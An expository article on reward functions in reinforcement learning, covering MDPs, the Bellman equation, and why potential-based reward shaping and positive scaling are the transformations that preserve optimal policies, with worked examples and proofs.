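# Reward transformations that leave optimal policies unchanged

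## What is a reward function, and when do two of them ask for the same behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to every step the agent takes, and the agent's task is to make the total of these numbers over time as large as possible on average. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) state the underlying idea as the "reward hypothesis", that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such numbers.

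However, different reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged. Some less obvious changes also preserve it, but many changes that seem harmless can alter it.

Designers of learning systems meet this problem when rewards are sparse. A chess program rewarded only at the end of the game gets very little feedback on any single move, so a designer might add smaller rewards along the way. Sutton and Barto warn that a program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game as a result. The designer needs additions that speed up learning without changing the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that one family of additions, potential shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

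Rewards for complex tasks are hard to write by hand, so researchers often try to infer them from behaviour, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two rewards lead to the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. This ambiguity can be very large. Suppose that the agent follows a softmax rule, under which better actions are more probable but no action has probability zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the agent's own choice probabilities is then a reward that would produce exactly those choices, so an observer could fit the behaviour with a reward that only restates it. An observer who only wants to compute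 an optimal policy can still use any inferred reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one.

### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with six parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function τ, a probability distribution μ₀ over initial states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability τ(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is strictly between 0 and 1.

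A trajectory ξ is an infinite sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

This sum is always finite because γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Many tasks end, however. To cover them with the same formula, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0. The infinite sum then equals the sum up to the end of the episode.

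A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if, in each state, one action has probability 1. Four quantities measure how good a policy is, or how good an action is if the agent follows the policy afterwards. In the formulas, E stands for an expectation over the policy's random choices and the environment's random transitions.

- The value of a state is the expected return from that state: V^π(s) = E[G(ξ) | s₀ = s].
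- The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it once and following π from then on: Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)], with s′ drawn from τ(· | s, a).
- The advantage is the difference between them: Adv^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).
- The expected return of the policy as a whole averages the values of the starting states: J(π) = E[V^π(s₀)], with s₀ drawn from μ₀.

The advantage measures what the agent gains by departing from π for one step. It is the most relevant quantity for comparing rewards because it does not change when a state's value and the Q-values of all its actions rise by the same amount.

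### The Bellman optimality equation

The optimal value V⋆(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s. It obeys a recursive condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

V⋆(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′)]

The optimal Q-value Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal value of the state, V⋆(s), is the largest Q⋆(s, a) over all actions a. The optimal advantage, Adv⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), is therefore never positive, and it is zero exactly when a is an optimal action.

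The equation has exactly one solution. The standard argument treats the right-hand side as an operation that turns any guess at the values into a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new guesses differ by at most γd, because the operation multiplies the next state's value by γ. The operation leaves a solution unchanged, so the largest difference between two solutions can't shrink, and since γ is less than 1, that difference must be zero. Batra (2026) writes out this argument for one family of rewards in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*.

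An action is optimal in a state if it has the largest Q⋆ there, and a policy is optimal if, in every state, it gives positive probability only to optimal actions. This definition, from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), is slightly stricter than the one in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which requires only that the policy have the largest J(π). A policy with the largest J(π) may still choose badly in states it never visits.

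### A small example

Consider an environment with two decision states, A and B, and an absorbing end state. The agent starts in A.

In state A, the action "take" ends the episode with reward 1. The action "wait" gives reward 0, then leads to state B with probability 0.8 and ends the episode with probability 0.2. In B, "collect" ends the episode with reward 2, and "return" gives reward 0 and leads back to A. The discount factor is 0.9.

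So the agent can have a small reward now or run a one-in-five risk of getting nothing for the chance of a reward twice as large. The end state has value 0, and the Bellman optimality equation becomes a pair of equations:

V⋆(A) = max{1, 0.9 × (0.8 × V⋆(B) + 0.2 × 0)} = max{1, 0.72 × V⋆(B)}

V⋆(B) = max{2, 0.9 × V⋆(A)}

The action "return" makes a loop, so neither value can be worked out before the other, but we can guess the best action in B and check it. Suppose that collecting is best in B. Then V⋆(B) = 2, and waiting in A is worth 0.72 × 2 = 1.44. This is more than the 1 from taking, so V⋆(A) = 1.44. Returning from B is then worth 0.9 × 1.44 = 1.296, which is less than 2, so the guess is consistent. Since the equation has only one solution, these values are correct.

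(The opposite guess fails quickly. If returning were better than collecting, V⋆(A) would have to exceed 2/0.9, or about 2.22. Taking pays only 1, so waiting would have to be the best action in A, and V⋆(A) would equal 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648 times itself. Only zero satisfies that.)

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | Q⋆ | Adv⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 1 | end | 1 | −0.44 |
| A | wait | 0 | B (0.8) or end (0.2) | 1.44 | 0 |
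| B | collect | 2 | end | 2 | 0 |
| B | return | 0 | A | 1.296 | −0.704 |

The only optimal policy is to wait in A and collect in B, which has an expected return of 1.44 from the start in A. Taking in A has a return of 1, whatever the policy would do in B. Waiting in A and returning from B loops between the two states until the episode ends by chance, with a return of 0.

Changing the example slightly shows why the definition of an optimal policy covers every state. Suppose "take" gives a reward of 2 instead of 1. Taking is now the best action in A, and an agent that takes never reaches B. A policy that takes in A and returns from B therefore has the largest possible J, which is 2, even though returning from B is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and collecting there is worth 2. The stricter definition excludes this policy and makes the set of optimal policies independent of where the agent starts.

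### Equivalent rewards

Calling two rewards equivalent means that an equivalence relation holds between them. Every reward is equivalent to itself; if R₁ is equivalent to R₂, then R₂ is equivalent to R₁; and if R₁ is equivalent to R₂ and R₂ to R₃, then R₁ is equivalent to R₃. The relation therefore sorts all rewards into equivalence classes, with each reward in exactly one class.

Skalse and colleagues define an equivalence relation using any object f(R) that can be computed from a reward R. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent when f(R₁) = f(R₂). This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive because equality is. The choice of f determines which rewards count as equivalent. The classes are small when f(R) is the table of optimal Q-values, since all the numbers must match, and much larger when f(R) is the set of optimal policies.

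In the example, five transitions are possible before the episode ends (waiting accounts for two of them), so a reward is a choice of five real numbers. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the optimal set of some reward exactly when it consists of every policy that uses only permitted actions, for some choice of a non-empty set of permitted actions in each state. One such reward gives 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others. The two actions in A give three non-empty sets to choose from, and there are another three in B, so the five-dimensional space of rewards falls into only nine classes.

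If two policies are both optimal, any policy that mixes their actions state by state is also optimal. So when more than one direction is allowed, no reward function can make the optimal policies exactly those that always go in the same direction. A reward function also cannot make a randomised policy the only optimal one.

### What stays fixed

Whether two rewards have the same optimal policies depends on the transition function and the discount factor as well as the rewards themselves, and somebody may care about more than the optimal policies. To illustrate, let R₁ be the original reward in the example, and let R₂ be identical except that "take" gives −1. Under R₂, waiting is still worth 1.44 and taking is worth −1, so waiting and collecting are still the only optimal actions. R₁ and R₂ therefore have the same optimal policy in the environment as described.

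If the environment changes so that waiting leads to B with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9. The agent should then take under R₁ but still wait under R₂. Equivalence in one environment is thus much weaker than equivalence in all of them. Gleave and colleagues describe how this could cause a failure in practice. A user ranks three states, and a learning algorithm arrives at a reward that has the right favourite but reverses the other two. While the favourite is reachable, the agent goes there and nobody notices the error. If the favourite becomes unreachable in deployment, the agent goes to the state the user likes least.

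This is why Gleave and colleagues fix only the states, the actions and the discount factor, and ask for the same optimal policies under every transition function and every initial distribution. Skalse and Abate instead fix one transition function and one discount factor. Their version is the right one for someone who will use a reward only where it was learned, and it lets in many more pairs of rewards. At the extreme, take an environment in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. If rewards depend only on the states visited, every policy is optimal under every reward, and all such rewards are equivalent. (One can also turn the whole question round, as Batra does, by asking which transition functions have the same optimal actions for every reward in a given class.)

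The discount factor matters in the same way. With a general γ and the original probability of 0.8, waiting in the example is worth 1.6γ. Under R₁ this beats taking only if γ is above 0.625. At γ = 0.5 waiting is worth 0.8, so R₁ makes "take" optimal while R₂ still makes "wait" optimal. Sutton and Barto give a simpler version of this trade-off as an exercise. An agent repeatedly chooses between two loops of two steps each, one with rewards 1 and then 0, the other with rewards 0 and then 2. The choice depends on whether 1 or 2γ is larger, so the first loop is optimal when γ is below 0.5, the second when it is above 0.5, and both when it is exactly 0.5. Two reward functions that have the same optimal policies at one discount factor may not have the same ones at another, so a claim of equivalence has to specify whether it covers one value of γ or all of them.

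The remaining choice is how much of the behaviour has to match. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes equality of optimal policies as the classical criterion, but also considers tasks that consist of an ordering of policies. We can therefore require two rewards to have the same policy ordering, meaning that they rank all policies alike by expected return. Rewards that meet this requirement also have the same optimal policies, but the requirement is stricter because two rewards can share their optimal policies and still rank the others differently, as R₁ and R₂ do. Under R₁, taking at once (return 1) is better than waiting and then returning from B (return 0). Under R₂, it is worse (−1 against 0).

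This difference is irrelevant for an agent that acts optimally. However, Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often come with no guarantee of finding an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering. If the agent in the example never discovered "collect" during training, it would have to choose between taking and going round the loop, and R₁ and R₂ would favour opposite choices.

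## Which changes to a reward are safe in every environment?

In the example, R₁ and R₂ share their optimal policy only if waiting leads to B often enough and the discount factor is high enough. Designers who don't know the environment's dynamics can't check conditions like these, so they need changes that keep the optimal policies the same under every transition function. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified two: multiplying every reward by a positive number, and adding a difference of potentials, now known as potential shaping. They also proved that any other change may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

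### Multiplying by a constant

Multiplying every reward by a number c multiplies the return of every trajectory by c, and therefore the expected return of every policy. If c is positive, a policy that was better than another remains better, by c times the old margin. This holds for any transition function. In the example, doubling the rewards makes waiting in A worth 2.88 and taking worth 2, so the gap between them grows from 0.44 to 0.88.

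If c is zero, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal. The set of optimal policies therefore grows, unless every policy was already optimal.

A negative c reverses the ranking of whole policies, so the worst policy becomes the best. With c = −1 in the example, taking gives −1, collecting gives −2, and waiting and returning still give 0. The best policy is now to wait in A and return from B until the episode ends by chance, which had the lowest return under the original reward. Waiting in A is still an optimal action because the original best and worst policies both start with it.

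### Potential shaping

Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, its potential. Potential shaping replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The prime on s still marks the next state, but on R, G, Q, V, J and Adv it marks the shaped version. On each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. A designer would normally choose a potential that is high near the goal, so that steps towards the goal earn a bonus and steps away from it incur a penalty. But the theorem holds for any Φ, including one that rewards steps away from the goal. Skalse and colleagues require a potential of 0 in an absorbing end state, which keeps the reward there at 0.

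The name comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* compares the shaping term to a conservative force such as gravity. The energy needed to move an object between two points against gravity does not depend on the route. Likewise, the discounted sum of the shaping terms along a trajectory depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps.

### A proof from the return

Over the first three steps of a trajectory, the shaping terms with their discounts are

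γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and after n steps it is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Since there are finitely many states, Φ is bounded, and γⁿ tends to zero. Over the whole trajectory only the starting potential is left:

G′(ξ) = G(ξ) − Φ(s₀)

Sums that collapse this way are called telescoping. Averaging over trajectories gives J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)], and *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the last term is the same for every policy, since the agent does not choose where it starts. Subtracting it therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. We can apply the same argument to each state as a starting point to cover the stricter definition, which requires a policy to be optimal from every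 state.

The terms cancel within each trajectory, before any probabilities enter, and this is why the dynamics are irrelevant. It also extends the result to agents that can't observe the full state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents that see only a few squares of a grid around them. The original theorem is about policies that depend on the state, but an identity that holds for every trajectory also covers policies that depend on a partial view. (Their episodes have a time limit, which leaves a small remainder.)

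The shaping terms cancel only if the exact term is added at every step. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, rewards the change in an estimated state value and cites the theorem in support. But it applies this signal to whole trajectories and normalises it, so the paper treats the theorem as a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the full training procedure.

### A proof from the Bellman equation

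The 1999 proof works with Q-values instead. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, goes through it line by line. It starts from the Bellman optimality equation in terms of Q⋆:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and subtract it again:

Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q⋆(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

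The subtracted Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The first three terms in the square brackets are now the shaped reward, so this is the Bellman optimality equation for R′, with Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) in the place of the Q-value. That equation has only one solution, and therefore

Q′⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the Q-values in a state fall by the same amount, so the same actions still have the largest Q-value. This step would fail if the potential also depended on the action, because subtracting different amounts from the Q-values can change which one is largest.

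### Policies that are not optimal

The telescoping argument never assumed that the policy was optimal, and the Bellman argument doesn't need to either. Course notes from MIT (2022) repeat the latter for a fixed policy, with the policy's own action in place of the maximum. For every policy π:

- Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)
- V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)
- Adv′^π(s, a) = Adv^π(s, a)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the third. Skalse and Abate suggest thinking of Φ(s) as credit assigned to the state, which is then subtracted from the total of every trajectory starting there.

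They also prove a converse. Suppose a change of reward lowers the return of every trajectory from each state s by a fixed amount Φ(s). The return from s is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state s′, so the first reward must change by −Φ(s) + γΦ(s′). So only potential shaping can shift returns by an amount that depends solely on the starting state.

Klassen notes that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy whose value is 0.1 below optimal under R is also 0.1 below optimal under R′. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state the more general fact that shaping preserves the ordering of all policies by return.

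Positive scaling also preserves this ordering, but it multiplies every shortfall by c, which changes the behaviour of an agent that follows a softmax rule. In one version that Skalse and colleagues study, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × Adv⋆(s, a)), where β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. With β = 1, such an agent waits in A with probability of about 0.61. Shaping the reward with any potential leaves this probability unchanged, whereas doubling the rewards raises it to about 0.71.

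### The example with a bad potential

Let Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −5 and Φ(end) = 0. This is a poor choice for helping the agent, because it penalises entering B, where the larger reward is.

| Transition | Original reward | 0.9 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| wait, to B | 0 | −4.5 − 1 = −5.5 | −5.5 |
| wait, to end | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
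| collect | 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 7 |
| return | 0 | 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 | 5.9 |

Waiting now looks terrible. Its expected immediate reward is 0.8 × (−5.5) + 0.2 × (−1) = −4.6, against 0 for taking. However, the agent recovers the loss once it is in B, where collecting is worth 7. The Q-value of waiting is therefore

Q′⋆(A, wait) = 0.8 × (−5.5 + 0.9 × 7) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.44

and the Q-value of taking is 0. Both are 1 lower than before, and the gap of 0.44 survives. In B, returning is worth 5.9 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 6.296. Both Q-values there are 5 higher than before, which leaves the gap at 0.704 and confirms that collecting is still best.

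The percentage of the optimal return that a policy achieves can change. Taking in A originally achieved 1 out of a possible 1.44, or about 69%, and now it achieves 0 out of 0.44. Whether a policy is "within 5% of optimal" therefore depends on which of several equivalent rewards we use. The absolute shortfall stays the same unless we rescale the reward.

At the other extreme, Klassen notes that setting Φ = V⋆ makes the shaped optimal value zero in every state. In the example, Φ(A) = 1.44 and Φ(B) = 2. The expected immediate rewards become −0.44 for taking, 0 for waiting, 0 for collecting and −0.704 for returning, which are the optimal advantages. An agent could then act optimally by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew V⋆ would not need to train the agent, but Klassen takes this result as a reason to use a rough estimate of V⋆ as the potential.

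### Adding a constant to every reward

Now take a process that never ends and add the same number c to every reward. Every trajectory's return rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies can't change. Skalse and Abate observe that this is a special case of potential shaping in which every state has the same potential. The shaping term is then γΦ − Φ, and setting it equal to c gives

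Φ = c/(γ − 1)

With γ = 0.9, adding c = 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −10 everywhere and raises every value by 10. Raising the potential of every state by k only subtracts (1 − γ)k from every reward, so the zero point of a potential is arbitrary in a never-ending process.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy in a task that ends if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts, because the agent collects the constant only until then.

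### Why loops give no advantage

Badly designed shaping rewards often make an agent go in circles. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle drove around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A simpler example in the slides has a row of positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100, where each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. If each step forward earns a bonus of 3, a step forward yields 2 and a step back yields −1, so the agent gains 1 from the pair and can collect more than the goal's reward by repeating it. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position, the step back cancels the bonus from the step forward, and the pair totals −2, as it did without any bonus.

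Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a faulty bonus that rewards any rise in the potential and ignores any fall. They calculated that an agent moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares could collect a discounted total of about 2.0, comparable to the return from reaching the goal. In 20 training runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task.

With discounting, the potentials do not cancel exactly around a loop. Over a loop of L steps from s₀ back to s₀, the discounted shaping rewards sum to (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), which is positive whenever Φ(s₀) is negative. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) therefore objects to the common statement that a cycle generates no shaping reward. The correct statement is that no policy can raise its total shaped return by looping.

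The shaped example has such a loop. Returning from B to A gives 5.9, and a wait in A that leads back to B gives −5.5 one step later, for a discounted sum of 5.9 − 0.9 × 5.5 = 0.95. The original rewards on this loop were zero, so the gain comes entirely from shaping. If the agent repeated the loop forever, each round would be worth 0.81 times the one before, for a total of 0.95/(1 − 0.81) = 5. But every trajectory from B receives a shaping total of −Φ(B) = 5. Collecting gives the full 5 in one step, on top of the original reward of 2. Returning to A and then ending the episode, either by taking or by an unlucky wait, gives a shaping total of 5.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 5.

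An agent that stands still can receive a positive shaping reward on every step. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's set-ups, the potential is −1 at the start and rises to 0 at the goal, and γ is 0.99. An agent that never leaves the start receives −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over the 324 steps of an episode. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gets about 1.1 from shaping, so a plot of undiscounted rewards could make the idle agent look better. With discounting, the shaping rewards total about 0.96 for standing still and 1 for reaching the goal, and only the agent that reaches the goal also receives the task reward.

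## Why is potential shaping the only addition that is always safe?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained the simulated bicycle that rode in circles around its starting point. It drove towards the goal for about half of each lap, so every lap earned the bonus for doing so. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe a similar failure in a robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball. The robot vibrates next to the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. For tasks without discounting, Parr's remedy is to make the added rewards sum to zero around every loop, as differences of potentials do.

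The same thing can happen in the example with states A and B. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each move from A to B, because the larger reward is in B. If the agent always waits in A and returns from B, the values are V(A) = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × V(B)) and V(B) = 0.9 × V(A), which gives about 2.27 in A and 2.05 in B. Collecting gives only 2, so the optimal policy is now to go round the loop until the episode ends by chance. That policy has a return of 0 under the original reward.

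Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus must be a difference of potentials to be safe in every environment.

### The theorem

Let F(s, a, s′) be the added reward, so that the new reward is R + F. F is potential-based if some function Φ satisfies F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every transition. The theorem fixes the states, the actions (at least two) and the discount factor:

If F is not potential-based, then for some transition function τ and reward R, no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

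*Robusta* (2021), a paper on using reinforcement learning to select input features for other models, restates the theorem in this form. F is fixed first, and τ and R may then depend on it, so we can look for an environment in which this particular F does harm. The theorem guarantees a case in which no optimal policy remains optimal after F is added, which is a stronger result than F removing a few policies from the optimal set.

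*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with proving in 1975 that shaping is safe. It calls the 1999 theorem a "partial converse" because the theorem assumes that any state can follow any other.

### Why a safe addition can't depend on the action

If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Adding a safe F must leave every policy optimal, so every policy must have the same expected return under F alone. *Calculus on MDPs* points out that this condition is also sufficient, since adding F to any reward then changes every policy's return by the same amount. An addition that always preserves the optimal policies therefore also preserves the whole policy ordering.

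The zero reward is not enough to prove the theorem, however. If F favours one action over another, adding F to the zero reward makes the favoured action the only optimal one, but that action was already optimal. To get a case in which no optimal policy remains optimal, we need an original reward that favours the other action, but by less than F favours the first.

A safe F cannot depend on the action. Suppose F(s, a, s′) is larger than F(s, b, s′) by d > 0. Choose an environment in which both a and b lead from s to s′ with certainty, and let R give d/2 for b, 0 for a, and a large penalty for any other action in s. What happens after s′ is the same in either case, so b is better than a by d/2 under R, but a is better than b by d/2 under R + F. Adding F therefore changes the optimal action in s. From here on we can write F(s, s′).

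### A direct route and a detour

Let s₀ be any state, and consider environments in which the agent stays in s₀ forever once it arrives. Assume for the moment that F(s₀, s₀) = 0, so staying there adds nothing. Let s₁ and s₂ be two other states. From s₁, one action leads straight to s₀ and every other action leads to s₂. From s₂, every action leads to s₀.

F adds F(s₁, s₀) to the direct route and F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₀) to the detour. Let Δ be the difference:

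Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₀) − F(s₁, s₀)

Let R give Δ/2 for the direct step from s₁ to s₀ and 0 for everything else. The two routes then have these returns:

| Reward | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| R | Δ/2 | 0 |
| R + F | F(s₁, s₀) + Δ/2 | F(s₁, s₀) + Δ |

If Δ is positive, the direct route is better before the addition and the detour is better after it. If Δ is negative, the reverse is true. A safe F must therefore have Δ = 0 for every choice of s₁ and s₂.

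For example, a smaller bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B gives Δ = 0.5 when s₁ = A, s₂ = B and s₀ is the end state. In the environment used in the proof, "take" ends the episode with a reward of 0.25, "wait" always leads to B, and both actions in B end the episode with a reward of 0. Without the bonus, the agent should take. With it, waiting is worth 0.5 and taking is still worth 0.25, so the optimal action changes to "wait".

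We also need Δ = 0 when some of the three states coincide. If s₂ is s₀, Δ is zero automatically. If s₁ is s₀, the agent chooses between staying in s₀ and making round trips through s₂. Staying earns Δ/2 on every step, for a total of Δ/(2(1 − γ)), and the round trips earn Δ/(1 − γ²) from F. The second total has the same sign and a larger magnitude, so the preference still reverses. If s₁ and s₂ are the same state, the agent chooses between leaving for s₀ and staying put. Under R + F, leaving is worth F(s₁, s₀) + Δ/2 and staying forever is worth F(s₁, s₀) + Δ/(1 − γ), which again reverses the preference.

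### Finding the potential

Setting Δ to zero and rearranging gives

F(s₁, s₂) = F(s₁, s₀) − γF(s₂, s₀)

If we define Φ(s) = −F(s, s₀), the right-hand side is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁). So F is potential-based, and its values on transitions into s₀ determine all its other values. This completes the proof for the case F(s₀, s₀) = 0.

If F(s₀, s₀) is some other number k, the agent collects k on every step after it arrives in s₀. The direct route arrives one step earlier and earns an extra γk, which the calculation above left out. We can deal with this by subtracting k from every value of F. Since γ is below 1, this is itself potential shaping with a constant potential, so it can't affect whether F is safe or whether it is potential-based. The proof then works for F − k. To restore the constant, we add k/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state, and the final formula is

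Φ(s) = −F(s, s₀) − γk/(1 − γ)

This is minus the total that F gives an agent that goes straight from s to s₀ and stays there.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) uses the same construction for games with several players. It considers Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy, instead of optimal policies. One player chooses between the direct route and the detour, and the other players' actions have no effect, so a non-potential F changes that player's equilibrium policy. The paper's calculation includes no rewards after the last state, which is correct if the game ends there. If the game continues forever, the constant needs the same treatment as above.

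### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about a single F that the designer adds whatever the reward is, so scaling is not a counterexample. Doubling the rewards in the example adds 1 to "take" and 2 to "collect", which is harmless because these additions match the existing rewards. But if "take" and "collect" both originally give 1, waiting is worth 0.72 and the agent should take. Adding the same 1 and 2 raises the reward for taking to 2 and for collecting to 3. Waiting is then worth 0.72 × 3 = 2.16 and becomes the best action.

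Nor does the theorem say that a non-potential F does harm in any particular environment. In the original example, a bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B makes waiting worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.84. Returning from B is worth 0.9 × 1.84 = 1.656, still less than the 2 from collecting, and the optimal policy is unchanged. The loop becomes attractive only when the bonus exceeds about 0.98. A designer who knows the dynamics and the original reward can do this calculation and keep the bonus. (There are also non-potential additions that are safe for every reward in one known environment, as a later section explains.)

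### When two given rewards always agree

Someone who has inferred a reward from behaviour may want to know whether it agrees with the true reward under every transition function, with both rewards held fixed. The two agree if they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. It is harder to determine whether rewards that differ in any other way can also agree.

Skalse and Abate first answer this for a very demanding criterion. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ meet it if, for every starting state, they give the same ranking by expected return to every pair of probability distributions over trajectories from that state. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds exactly when the rewards differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. The result holds for any number of states and actions.

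The proof compares each trajectory with a lottery. Among all trajectories from a state s, there is one with the highest return under R₁ and one with the lowest. (These exist because discounting makes the return depend very little on distant steps.) Any other trajectory from s has a return somewhere in between, so some lottery between the best and the worst is worth exactly the same. Since R₂ agrees with R₁ on all comparisons, the trajectory and the lottery must also be worth the same under R₂. This puts every return under R₂ on a straight line as a function of the return under R₁:

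G₂(ξ) = a × G₁(ξ) + b(s), with a positive

The factor a scales the reward. The remaining shift in returns depends only on the starting state, and only potential shaping can produce such a shift.

However, some of these lotteries can't arise in any environment. For example, an agent can never choose between landing in s₁ and landing in s₂ after taking the same action in the same state, because the environment attaches one probability distribution to each action in each state. Two rewards can therefore rank these outcomes differently and still rank the options the same way in every choice an agent could face.

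Skalse and Abate give an example of two rewards that order policies the same way under every transition function. Both are zero except when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. R₁ then gives 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, and R₂ swaps these two numbers. If taking a₁ in s₁ can lead to s₁ or s₂, its average reward is positive under both R₁ and R₂, so both rank policies by how often they take a₁ in s₁, with later times discounted. If it never leads to s₁ or s₂, the average reward is zero under both and all policies tie.

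Yet scaling and shaping can't turn R₁ into R₂. If R₂ were c times R₁ plus a shaping term, that term would be 0.5 − c for staying in s₁ and 1 − 0.5c for moving to s₂. A second action in s₁ has no reward under either R₁ or R₂, so its shaping terms are zero. Shaping terms can't depend on the action, so both expressions must also be zero, which would require c to be both 0.5 and 2.

This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem. R₂ − R₁ is not potential-based, so adding it to some other reward would produce suboptimal policies in some environment. A rule that swaps the two rewards above and leaves every other reward alone would also preserve the optimal policies under all dynamics. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only additions that are the same for every reward. Some summaries of the theorem are therefore too broad if taken literally. The 1999 abstract says that "any other transformation"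 may yield suboptimal policies, and Bahrpeyma describes the potential-based form as necessary up to a positive affine transformation, meaning scaling by a positive number and adding a constant.

Failing to find a suitable scale and potential for two rewards therefore does not prove that the rewards order policies differently in some environment. Skalse and Abate do not determine exactly which pairs of rewards have the same policy ordering under every transition function.

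### Shaping as a gradient

*Calculus on MDPs* makes the analogy between shaping and gravity mathematically precise. It uses a transition graph, in which each state is a point and each possible transition is an arrow labelled with its action. If Φ(s) is the height of state s, the ordinary gradient along an arrow is the change in height, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Including the discount factor gives the shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The return of a trajectory then corresponds to a line integral, the sum of a force along a path.

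A force field is conservative if the work it does along a path depends only on the path's endpoints. Since infinite trajectories have no last state, the paper defines a conservative reward as one that gives the same return to any two trajectories with the same starting state. Potential shaping has this property because its terms telescope. Conversely, if F is conservative, we can choose any trajectory from s and define Φ(s) as minus its return under F. Adding F then lowers every return from s by Φ(s), which only potential shaping can do. The potential in the necessity proof is a special case where the chosen trajectory goes directly to s₀ and stays there.

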